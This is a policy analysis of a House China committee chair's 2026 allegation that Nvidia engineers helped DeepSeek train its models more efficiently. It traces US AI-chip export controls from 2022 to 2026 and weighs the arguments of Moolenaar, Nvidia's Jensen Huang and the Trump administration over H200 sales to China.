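# The House China committee chair's claim that Nvidia helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently

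## Nvidia's China chips, DeepSeek, and how the letter came about

On January 28, 2026, Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, sent a four-page letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He alleged that staff of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, had helped the Chinese AI company DeepSeek train its models more efficiently. He added that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, now uses those models, and he asked for stricter conditions on chip exports. His evidence about Nvidia consists of short fragments quoted from the company's internal records.

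Moolenaar did not allege that Nvidia knew of any military use. He wrote that when Nvidia helped DeepSeek, the company looked like a civilian laboratory and was not on any US blacklist, so Nvidia gave it the support a legitimate commercial partner would receive. He and his critics disagree about what this implies for the H200, a more powerful chip that the US government had opened to Chinese buyers two weeks before his letter.

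### GPUs and GPU hours

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that carries out many simple calculations at once. Training a language model consists mostly of such calculations. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training software feeds the model text, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the parameters to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. One GPU would take far too long, so developers spread the work over thousands of them, and the chips have to keep exchanging partial results. A chip's usefulness for training therefore depends on both how fast it calculates and how fast it passes data to other chips.

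A GPU hour is one such chip running for one hour, and it is the usual measure of how much computing a training run used. The central figure in the letter is 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chip for the full training of a model called DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025) reports that DeepSeek said it had used about 2,000 chips. With that many chips, the run would last roughly 1,400 hours, or a little over eight weeks. Twice as many chips could in principle finish in half the time, using the same number of GPU hours. The figure means little without the name of the chip, since a faster GPU does more in an hour.

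### The US controls, from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, first restricted AI chips for China as a class in October 2022. The rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) went on public display on October 7 and was published on October 13, and its section on chips took effect on October 21. It covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and met other specifications set out in the rule, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). BIS would refuse a licence by default for most exports of these chips to China. The rule covered Nvidia's two leading data-centre chips, the A100 and the newer H100.

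Nvidia then made versions for China that stayed within the export limits. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how the company turned the A100 and H100 into the A800 and H800 by slowing the links between chips to 400 gigabytes per second. Its timeline lists both chips under October 2022, though the Reuters report it cites for the H800 dates from March 2023. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account that the House committee later quoted, Nvidia's engineers had no time to design a new chip, so they reduced the performance of the company's top product, in part by physically burning parts of the chip.

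BIS closed this gap a year later. On October 17, 2023, Nvidia (2023) told investors that a new rule would require licences for the A800 and H800 as well as for the originals. BIS now counted a chip's total processing performance and its performance density (roughly, computing power for the size of the chip), so slower links no longer exempted a fast chip from the controls. The rule was due to take effect on November 17, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the controls on its data-centre chips applied at once, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The H800 was therefore on open sale in China for about seven months at most. A Chinese company that trained a model on H800s in 2024 could have bought them legally before the controls applied.

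Nvidia announced its next chip for China, the H20, in November 2023. The H20 has fewer computing cores than the H100 but fast memory, which makes it better suited to inference (running a finished model) than to training. Export controls did not cover it until April 9, 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence for China. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia (2025) also reported that it sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter ending that month, before the licence requirement, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

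The US began loosening its restrictions in the summer of 2025. In August the government licensed some H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds, but Nvidia reported only about $60 million in revenue under those licences. In the second week of December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20 and one still in use across the American AI industry. Nellis, reporting for Reuters, called this a marked break with the practice of both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration.

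The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes two measures that put the decision into effect. On January 14, 2026, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow class of chips that includes the H200. The tariff collects the government's share as the chips pass through the United States for testing. On January 15, BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, with conditions that include a bar on military users. BIS granted a first licence, for small amounts, in February. Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales under the new programme when it published its annual report later that month.

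### DeepSeek and the shock of January 2025

Liang Wenfeng, already the founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer Quant, started DeepSeek in the Chinese city of Hangzhou in 2023. Press accounts, including Kahn's, often call the fund DeepSeek's owner, but Chinese corporate filings that the House committee collected show that a partnership named Ningbo Cheng'en held 99% of DeepSeek as of April 2025. Liang controlled the partnership through a majority stake. The fund and DeepSeek still had close ties, which the committee said included $420 million in initial funding and shared use of a computing cluster with 10,000 A100s. DeepSeek says those chips date from before the controls. The committee also listed links to the Chinese state, such as DeepSeek's place in a state-subsidised technology district. These links are weaker than state ownership, which the filings do not show.

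DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that works through a problem at length before answering. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run the models without DeepSeek's involvement.

On Monday, January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell almost 17%, a loss of nearly $600 billion in market value. DeepSeek's models seemed to rival the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost, which cast doubt on investors' assumption that the best AI would need ever more of Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek put its training cost at $5.6 million, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal (2025). Divided by V3's total GPU hours, that is about $2 per hour. Kahn contrasted DeepSeek's roughly 2,000 H800s with the 100,000 H100s in a data centre belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's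 AI company. This contrast somewhat exaggerates DeepSeek's efficiency, because it compares the chips used for one training run with all the chips at a site.

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, doubted DeepSeek's numbers. He said he had information that the company had secret access to 50,000 H100s, which would have meant it was less efficient than it appeared and suggested smuggling. Others accepted the numbers, including Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, who argued that US export limits had pushed Chinese researchers to find more efficient methods. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, replied that even an efficient developer does better with more and stronger chips, so the limits still hindered China. In his letter a year later, Moolenaar attributed part of the efficiency to Nvidia itself, an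 explanation neither side had offered.

### What the Select Committee can and cannot do

The House Select Committee on China can ask companies for records, publish its findings, recommend measures and press officials for briefings. It cannot grant, refuse or add conditions to an export licence; BIS does that under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company's answer to the committee therefore changes the rules only if the Commerce Department acts on it or Congress passes a law. Accordingly, in his letters to Lutnick, Moolenaar "recommends" measures and "requests" briefings by a given date.

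On January 29, 2025, within two days of the market fall, Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to National Security Advisor Michael Waltz about DeepSeek. They argued that BIS should update the controls faster, citing the H800 as a chip that Nvidia had designed to escape the rules, and rejected the view that DeepSeek had proved the controls useless (House Select Committee on China, 2025). They asked for controls on the H20, limits on Chinese AI in federal purchasing and critical infrastructure, and closer checks on chips that pass through countries such as Singapore.

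### "DeepSeek Unmasked"

On April 16, 2025, a week after the H20 restriction, the House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a short report with four findings. Very little of it rests on evidence the committee gathered itself. Most of the endnotes cite news stories, security companies' blogs and an analytics firm. The main exceptions are the corporate filings and a written statement from OpenAI.

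The first finding concerns data. DeepSeek's app collects users' chats, device details and typing patterns, and its own privacy policy says the data is stored on servers in China. The security company Feroot also found code in the web login page that connects to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. The committee conceded that the amount of data sent to China Mobile, if any, was unconfirmed.

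For its second finding, on censorship, the committee cited tests by the software company Promptfoo, in which the chatbot altered or suppressed 85% of its answers on politically sensitive topics. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), gave the figure as more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses, a different and far larger claim that the tests do not support.

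The third finding is that DeepSeek "highly likely" used distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, to copy American models in breach of their terms of use. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract reasoning outputs, and had used OpenAI models to grade responses and filter training data. OpenAI was well placed to see how its models were being used, but it is also a direct competitor of DeepSeek, and the committee published OpenAI's conclusions without the supporting logs.

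The fourth finding, on chips, leads most directly to the letter. The committee repeated an estimate by the analytics firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 Nvidia chips: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. It described tens of thousands of these as restricted from export to China. That was correct by April 2025, but it is little evidence of how DeepSeek got them. A Chinese buyer could have acquired the A100s without a licence before October 2022, the H800s until October 2023 and the H20s until the week before the report appeared. On the estimate alone, only the H100s raise a strong suspicion of evasion.

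The committee also wrote that Singapore had charged three people over illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. But according to the Reuters headline in its endnote, the charge was fraud, and the media had linked the case to Nvidia chips.

In its report, the committee criticized Nvidia over chip design and did not allege that the company's engineers had helped DeepSeek with training. Moolenaar's press release listed "Corporate Complicity" among the key findings and accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of ordering a modified chip to exploit loopholes after the restrictions of October 2023. The report places this episode after the 2022 controls, which fits the history of the A800 and H800 better. The Democrats' version of the press release, House Select Committee on China's *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), leaves out the accusation.

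### From the document request to the letter

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi both signed a letter to Nvidia that accompanied the report. They asked for details, by April 30, 2025, of customers in 11 Asian countries, especially Malaysia and Singapore, that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020. Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025), a law firm's summary, also lists requests for Nvidia's contracts with Chinese entities under US restrictions and its communications with DeepSeek. Most of the requests were meant to find smuggling routes. Nvidia replied publicly that it follows the government's export directions "to the letter" and that the products it bills to Singapore go to places such as the United States and Taiwan, not to China.

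The records that Moolenaar later quoted most likely came from the request for communications with DeepSeek. He wrote only that the committee had asked Nvidia for documents to understand its relationship with DeepSeek, and that Nvidia had produced them. He did not say when Nvidia did so, and he cited the records without titles, dates or page numbers. Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard of Hong Kong, said the records cover Nvidia's activities in 2024, the year DeepSeek built V3.

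The administration loosened the rules during the committee's inquiry, and Moolenaar objected at each step. On July 18, 2025, he wrote to Lutnick opposing renewed H20 sales (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review*, 2025). On December 12, days after the H200 announcement, Moolenaar (2025) praised the president's aims, voiced "serious concerns" about the decision and asked for a briefing by January 15, 2026, on the analysis behind it. BIS issued the H200 rule on the day of that deadline.

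The letter about Nvidia and DeepSeek, which no Democrat signed, followed 13 days later. By then it was too late for Moolenaar to stop the H200 decision before it took effect, and his requests concerned how strictly the Commerce Department would apply it. He asked for a briefing by February 13. Reuters saw the letter on the day he sent it, and the committee announced it on January 29.

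## Moolenaar's argument for stricter export safeguards

The House Select Committee on China letter opens with a summary of Moolenaar's argument, which moves from Nvidia's support for DeepSeek to the H200, and then gives the details. The paragraphs below present the strongest version of that argument.

1. Nvidia gave DeepSeek extensive technical support, according to its own records.
2. The support let DeepSeek get near-frontier results from the H800, a chip that the US had by then restricted, and so weakened the controls.
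3. DeepSeek looked civilian at the time, so Nvidia treated it as a partner due "standard technical support".
4. The PLA later took up DeepSeek's models, according to procurement records and press accounts that two Washington think tanks had collected.
5. No seller could have foreseen this. China's policy of military-civil fusion removes the line between civilian and military development, and Chinese law makes every company cooperate with state intelligence.
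6. An exporter of H200s must nonetheless certify that the chips will not serve military users, which is the judgment Nvidia could not make about DeepSeek.

He concludes that such a certificate is worth little without strict licensing and enforcement. He writes that the Commerce Department should insist on both, "even if such enforcement effectively prevents H200 exports to the PRC altogether".

### What Moolenaar concedes to Nvidia

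Moolenaar grants that Nvidia acted in good faith and does not accuse it of breaking any law or export rule. The closest he comes is saying that its help undermined the bottleneck US policy was supposed to create. He does accuse DeepSeek of wrongdoing, including stealing American companies' intellectual property, repeating accusations from the committee's April 2025 report.

Moolenaar argues that more care by Nvidia would not have been enough, so his concession that the company did not ignore warning signs helps his case. If it had ignored them, the obvious remedy would be to penalise Nvidia, and other exporters could promise to be more careful.

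Moolenaar is less consistent about Nvidia's support, calling it "extensive" when describing what DeepSeek gained and "standard" when explaining why Nvidia gave it. Both could be true, since a large chipmaker may do a great deal for every important customer. But if the support was standard, other Chinese developers probably received it too, which makes it a weaker explanation for DeepSeek's unusual results.

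### Military-civil fusion and the limits of a certificate

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian technology available to its armed forces. Moolenaar cites it alongside a claim that Chinese law compels all entities to cooperate with state intelligence. He names no statute, but such claims usually refer to Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work.

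A certificate about military use can turn out false because the buyer hides existing work for the military, or because the military takes an interest in a civilian buyer after the sale. Moolenaar writes that DeepSeek's "true nature" became clear only later, which suggests concealment, but the facts he gives fit later adoption by the military better. The earliest report of military use in his footnotes dates from March 2025, two months after DeepSeek became world-famous with models that anyone could download. Later adoption is the harder problem for a licensing office because no background check on the buyer would reveal it.

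The legal duty to cooperate is more relevant to the chips. If a Chinese security agency demanded computing time on a company's H200s, the company might find it hard to refuse, whatever it had promised Nvidia.

Moolenaar overstates when he writes that the policy makes it "impossible" to tell commercial from military entities. The US government keeps lists of Chinese military companies, and he relies on one of them in his letter when he describes where DeepSeek sends data. His argument needs only the weaker claim that a seller cannot reliably rule out a later benefit to the military.

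### The step from models to chips

Moolenaar's argument has a gap, because the H200 rule restricts access to chips, while he reports that the PLA got models from DeepSeek. As he describes the rule, a licensed buyer may not transfer the chips to military or security bodies or let them use the chips remotely. A Chinese company could keep its H200s in its own data centre, deny the PLA access to them, and use them to train and publish an open-weight model. The PLA could then download the model without the company having broken any of the conditions he describes.

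Moolenaar nevertheless writes that sales to apparently civilian buyers will "inevitably" lead to violations of the military end-use restrictions. This follows if using a model counts as using the chips that trained it, or if civilian buyers will eventually share their chips with the military. He does not argue that using a model counts as using the chips. To support the claim about sharing, he appeals generally to Chinese policy and law but cites no case of a civilian buyer doing so. The next day, the House Select Committee on China further blurred the difference between using chips and using models by heading its press release "Nvidia Products Used by DeepSeek, People's Liberation Army", although the letter describes the PLA using DeepSeek's models.

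Moolenaar could instead have argued from the purpose of the rule. The US bars military users in order to deny the PLA the benefit of American chips. If a civilian laboratory uses those chips to build models that the PLA can use, the rule fails in its purpose even when every buyer obeys it. But the same argument would also apply to open-weight models that American companies publish, since the PLA can download those too.

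### Which premises the conclusion depends on

Moolenaar's argument for stricter export safeguards does not depend on the headline claim that Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek, or on the claim about training efficiency. If Nvidia had shipped the H800s and never spoken to DeepSeek again, DeepSeek would still have looked civilian, the PLA could still have adopted its models, and a certificate from Nvidia would still have been unreliable.

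These two claims strengthen the argument somewhat. Engineers who work with a customer learn more about it than sales staff do, so if even they noticed nothing, there is more reason not to rely on sellers. And the more Nvidia's help improved DeepSeek's models, the more the PLA gained from them.

The conclusion depends much more on DeepSeek having looked like a civilian company. If there had been clear signs of military ties in 2024, the lesson would be that Nvidia should have checked more carefully, and a certificate backed by a proper check might be useful.

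If the reports of PLA use proved wrong, Moolenaar would lose his only worked example. His general claim about military-civil fusion would remain as a claim about Chinese policy, but he would have no example of an honest seller unknowingly supplying the military because of it. He also needs the general claim to extend his argument from one company to every Chinese buyer, because one bad outcome among many customers would not make certificates worthless. He gives no estimate of how often civilian buyers end up serving the military.

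It is unclear how much the certificate matters by itself, since officials still review each application and the BIS (2026) rule covers only chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. BIS says the Chinese buyer must also have procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent party must test the chips in the United States. A summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, also lists safeguards on remote access. Moolenaar welcomes these conditions but worries that they will become formalities.

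### What he asked the Commerce Department to do

Moolenaar made two recommendations and asked for a briefing on them, and on enforcement of the H200 rule, by February 13, 2026.

- **Guidance on H200 end users.** The department should explain how it will apply the restrictions, with measures that reliably keep prohibited users from the kind of access the PLA gained from DeepSeek.
- **A rulemaking on Chinese AI models.** The department's Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, which can restrict foreign technology in the United States, should propose rules for particular sectors on models from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

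Neither recommendation would limit the technical support that Nvidia gives Chinese customers, although the letter's main allegation concerns that support. In a July 2025 letter about the H20, Moolenaar had come closer to addressing it by asking about pending licence applications for any "technology, goods, or services" that would help China train or run advanced AI (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

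The request for guidance is also hard to reconcile with the claim that no one can tell a civilian buyer from a military one. Guidance would help only if it gave exporters or officials something that Nvidia lacked in 2024, such as intelligence about buyers or inspections after delivery. Moolenaar does not name any such measure. Without one, the guidance would come close to a ban, and his remark about ending exports altogether suggests that he would accept one.

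The rulemaking is based on separate evidence, mainly the security company CrowdStrike's test of code written by DeepSeek-R1. It concerns American users of Chinese models, so the case for it and Moolenaar's claims about Nvidia do not depend on each other.

### His other letters on chip sales

Moolenaar opposed H200 sales before he commented on Nvidia's engineers. In a letter dated December 12, 2025, published by the House Select Committee on China, he based his argument on the total computing power available to each country. Press reports had said that White House officials were impressed by CloudMatrix 384, a system from the Chinese company Huawei that matched a leading Nvidia system. Moolenaar replied that Huawei's system needed more than five times as many chips to match Nvidia's. He added that key parts of Huawei's best chip came from Taiwan and South Korea, and that China might be unable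 to make that chip at scale on its own. He cited an estimate that the United States held about 75% of the world's AI computing power, and argued that selling China potentially millions of H200s would erode that lead.

This argument does not depend on who the buyer is. A chip sold to an entirely civilian company adds as much to China's total as any other, so even a perfect certificate would not resolve the objection. Moolenaar would therefore still have a reason to oppose H200 sales even if his whole case about DeepSeek failed.

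The two letters differ in emphasis. In December Moolenaar wrote that aggregate computing power, "not theoretical per-chip efficiency", would drive progress, and less than seven weeks later he complained that Nvidia had made DeepSeek more efficient. The positions are compatible because the gains from more chips and greater efficiency multiply. A developer that halves the GPU hours needed for a model can train two such models in the time one used to take, or four with twice the chips.

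On January 14, 2026, the day before the H200 rule took effect, Moolenaar wrote again, this time about supply. In the letter from the House Select Committee on China, he first praised the rule for also requiring applicants to certify that the United States has enough of the chip, that exports will not delay American orders, and that they will not divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. He then argued that a worldwide memory shortage might make this impossible. The H200 uses HBM3E, a fast stacked memory that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also need. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, against a reported stock of about 700,000. On those figures, Nvidia would have to make at least 1.3 million more. The passage he quoted from the rule does not mention memory, so his case depends on showing that the shortage would delay American orders. He asked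 for a briefing by January 25.

In both January letters, Moolenaar commended a condition that the administration had written and argued that honest compliance with it could stop most or all of the sales. This allowed him to press for a near-ban without openly opposing the president.

### Support in both parties

Democrats were blunter, calling the H200 approval "a colossal economic and national security failure" in a joint statement of December 2025 quoted by MeriTalk, a trade publication. The office of Rep. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, published a January 12, 2026, letter to Lutnick in which members of Congress expressed their "alarm and opposition" (Office of Rep. Amo, 2026). On the Republican side, Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, warned the House Foreign Affairs Committee on January 14 about myths that he thought were misleading policymakers.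 He chairs the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), which published his testimony as *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) and is one of the two think tanks Moolenaar cites on the PLA.

By late 2026, both parties in Congress shared Moolenaar's concern, though they blamed different people. The senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, wrote in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) that Commerce had approved H200 sales to companies with government and military ties, and that some of the buyers had no physical presence at their listed addresses. If they are right, this supports Moolenaar's worry about paper assurances more directly than the DeepSeek case does, because it concerns actual buyers of the H200. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, the Republican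 chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". His Democratic counterpart, Elizabeth Warren, blamed both Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the administration, according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

By then, Moolenaar no longer gave Nvidia the benefit of the doubt. Two House committees questioned Huang under oath on December 1, in part about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. The Justice Department was reportedly investigating Megaspeed for diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026). Huang said he was not aware that China's military used Nvidia chips and would defer to the government on such matters, according to a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority,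 *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). His answer fits the January argument, since a company that leaves such judgments to the government is poorly placed to certify them. But it is weak evidence of what Nvidia as a whole knew, because Huang also testified that the general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance.

After Teter's interview the next day, Moolenaar said in a statement from the House Select Committee on China that Nvidia had shown "a pattern of disregard for national security". He argued that news organisations with far fewer resources had documented the dangers, so a real effort by Nvidia would have found them too. In January he had written that no one could tell a civilian buyer from a military one. The two arguments differ partly because they concern different customers. A determined seller can look for signs of smuggling,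 such as false addresses and missing servers, and a duty to check buyers could reduce it. But no check on DeepSeek in 2024 would have shown that the PLA would later download its models.

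## The replies from Nvidia, the Trump administration and China

In the first Reuters report on the letter, carried by The Standard, Nvidia said that Chinese manufacturers already make "more than enough" chips for the country's armed forces, with "millions to spare". It added that the Chinese military had no more reason to depend on American technology than the American military had to use Chinese technology. In a longer version of the statement, published in 3DTested's *Nvidia says Chinese military dependence on American tech would be 'nonsensical'*, Nvidia also said that the administration's critics "are unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors" and that American industry should compete for "vetted and approved commercial businesses".

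In its published statement, Nvidia neither denied that its staff had helped DeepSeek nor described what they had done, as 3DTested pointed out at the time. This is not an admission, since a chipmaker has ordinary reasons not to discuss a customer's engineering in public. But Nvidia did not respond in the statement to the company records that Moolenaar had quoted.

Nvidia was also answering a claim about chips, but Moolenaar had written that the PLA uses DeepSeek's models. The PLA could run those models entirely on Chinese chips and still benefit from whatever Nvidia did for DeepSeek in 2024. Nvidia's reply answers the committee's publicity better than it answers the letter. The next day, the committee wrote on X about Nvidia technology that "ends up powering China's military", according to *US lawmakers say Nvidia AI tech 'powering China's military'* (2026), an AFP report published by SpaceDaily.

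Jensen Huang had given the reasoning behind the statement six months earlier, in the CNN interview that Moolenaar quoted ("we don't have to worry"). He said China's military "simply can't rely on" American chips because the supply "could be limited at any time", and that China already has plenty of computing capacity (TechSpot's *Jensen Huang downplays fears over Nvidia chips being used by China's military*). The risk of a cutoff is a good reason for a military planner not to build a long-lived system around American chips, but a weaker reason not to use chips that have already arrived, since those would keep working after a ban.

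Nvidia gave no figures for the "millions to spare", and its statement did not address the procurement records that Moolenaar had cited. He and the company also disagree about how well supplied China is. In his earlier letters on the H200, he stressed Huawei's limited output and the size of Chinese orders for the American chip, which suggest a shortage among commercial buyers. Nvidia's claim could still be true if the military needs only a small share of China's computing power and has priority for domestic chips.

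### Ordinary support for a lawful customer

Nvidia could also argue that it did nothing unusual. It did not say so in its published statement, but Moolenaar supplied much of the case himself in his letter (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). He conceded that DeepSeek looked like a civilian customer and received "standard" support, and DeepSeek could have bought its H800s lawfully.

Helping such a customer is part of selling the product. A GPU is hard to program well, and buyers judge it by how fast it runs their software. Chipmakers therefore employ engineers to help customers find and fix what slows their programs. If Nvidia had withdrawn that help when the H800 came under US export controls, the chips would have stayed in China, and DeepSeek would have had to tune its software alone or consider another supplier.

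Nvidia also gains from the work. Moolenaar quotes the company as saying it dealt with DeepSeek "to promote the [AI] ecosystem flywheel and improve NVIDIA's products". In this flywheel, developers write software for Nvidia's chips, which makes the chips more useful and increases sales. The extra revenue pays for better chips, which attract more developers. A customer that pushes the hardware to its limits also shows Nvidia what to improve.

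This defence is weakened by the fact that the records cover 2024, after the H800 had come under US export controls. Help that gets more out of each chip already in China works against the purpose of those controls, even if it was lawful. Whether it was lawful depends on how the export rules treat technical assistance. Nvidia's defenders can reply that the government decides how far its controls reach and that a company should not have to guess at unwritten restrictions.

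Huang has taken that position himself. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that "The U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully". Two days earlier, in a sworn interview with two House committees, he accepted the need for strong licensing rules. He also said he would sell to a company involved in a genocide if the law allowed it, according to the summary in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committees' chairmen are hostile to him and chose the excerpts, but the answer follows from his position, which leaves every judgment about a lawful buyer to the government.

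According to the same summary, Huang said he had no knowledge of the Chinese national security laws on which Moolenaar's argument partly rests. He did concede to the senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics".

### Huang's case for selling to China

More broadly, Huang wants all the world's AI developers to build on what he calls the "American tech stack", meaning American chips and the software that goes with them. Software written for one maker's AI chips usually needs rework before it runs well on another's, so developers tend to stay with the hardware they know.

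China matters to this plan because so many of the developers are there. In October 2025 Huang said that about half of the world's AI researchers were in China and called it "a mistake to not have those researchers build AI on American technology", Fortune (2025) reported. In May he had instead said that "50% of the world's AI researchers are Chinese", according to TMTPost's *Half of Global AI Talent Is Chinese, U.S. Curbs Are a Mistake* (2025). That figure would include Chinese researchers at American companies, who can use any Nvidia chip they like. His argument depends on the October claim that half are in China, since export controls limit only what people there can buy.

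If the United States refuses to sell, Huang expects Chinese developers to turn to Chinese suppliers, above all Huawei. Those suppliers would then have the revenue to improve their chips, and developers would write a large body of software for those chips. Dao Insights' *50% AI researchers are Chinese* describes his argument that China, having built a "rich ecosystem" without American companies, would then spread its technology "all around the world". Nvidia would have to compete with Huawei in countries that no American export rule covers. On this view, the controls make the United States lose the lead they are meant to protect. "Depriving someone of technology is not a goal, it's a tactic", he told CNN in July 2025, as quoted by Notebookcheck.

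He held to this through 2026. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that in April he said conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". In December he told House members that banning all sales would push China to build up its own industry. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reported that he accepted that national security must set some boundaries. He also told the Senate that America should have the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. He therefore accepts some limits on trade, so Moolenaar's question about how to police the permitted sales applies to his policy too.

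Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. Huang told CNBC in May 2025 that the Chinese market would probably be worth $50 billion within two or three years, and that missing it would be "a tremendous loss" for an American company (Fortune (2025)). This interest is a reason to want evidence from someone else, though it does not make his argument wrong.

When Trump announced the H200 decision, Moolenaar replied that selling the chips would not keep China dependent for long. He told Reuters, in a report carried by Profit as *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025), that China would "rip off" Nvidia's technology, mass-produce it and try to end Nvidia as a competitor. On this view, Huawei gets stronger whether or not the United States sells, and the sales give China more computing power in the meantime.

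Huang's case for selling chips to China is also in tension with his reassurance about the PLA. He says the Chinese military will avoid American chips because Washington could cut them off. Chinese cloud companies face the same risk, and they have seen the US restrict successive Nvidia chips since 2022. If the risk is enough to deter the military, it should at least push commercial buyers to keep a domestic alternative, and American sales would then slow Huawei less than Huang hopes. The two claims are compatible if companies care more about performance and less about security of supply than an army does, because they are under pressure to keep up with competitors this year.

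Both sides can use DeepSeek as evidence. Huang has pointed to its success as a sign that controls cannot stop Chinese progress, and in January 2025 Nvidia said that DeepSeek's advances showed how useful Nvidia's chips were in the Chinese market (The Standard's *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips*). If Moolenaar is right that Nvidia's engineers produced much of the efficiency, the success is weaker evidence of what Chinese developers can do when cut off from American companies. It would also be an example of a leading Chinese laboratory building on American hardware, as Huang recommends. Moolenaar and Huang disagree about whether that outcome was good for the United States.

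### The administration's reasons

The Commerce Department, to which Moolenaar had written, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the letter. The administration had given its reasons for the H200 decision seven weeks earlier.

President Trump gave mostly economic reasons for the policy. He wrote on December 8, 2025 that it would "support American Jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American Taxpayers" (Trump (2025), in *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25*). The benefit to taxpayers was the government's 25% share of the sales. He promised conditions that would protect national security, and he left Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips out of the deal.

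In the same post he said the Biden administration had forced companies to spend billions on weaker chips for China, which he called "degraded" products "that nobody wanted". The H800 was one of these chips. Nvidia's H20 sales in early 2025 showed that Chinese buyers did want them.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made an argument closer to Huang's. He first used it in July 2025 for the H20, which he called a "deprecated chip", according to *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025). He said the United States was not selling China "the latest and greatest chips" but could still take business from Huawei. *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that he also expected the sales to limit Huawei's share of the global market.

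This reasoning is harder to apply to the H200, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, rated almost six times as powerful as the H20. The institute rated Blackwell only about 1.5 times as powerful as the H200 for training, but five times as powerful for inference. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials saw the H200 as a compromise between sending Blackwell, which would give away too much, and sending nothing, which would help Huawei sell its own chips in China. Nvidia called the result a "thoughtful balance".

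Within days Sacks was unsure that the policy would work. "They're rejecting our chips", he said on December 12, citing a news article, and attributed this to China's wish for "semiconductor independence" (TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*). If he was right, American licensing alone could not take customers from Huawei, because Beijing would also have to let them buy American chips. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist who had left the State Department that summer, expected Chinese companies to buy the H200 anyway because it "is better than every chip the Chinese can make".

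Nvidia and the government have both moved somewhat from their positions of January 2026. Huang resigned in November 2026 and returned 11 days later at Trump's behest. While he was gone, Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping the H200 to China. BIS issued a new export rule the same month, part of a wider tightening that Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, expect to last. Huang's argument still has supporters in the administration, though Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead.

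### China's replies

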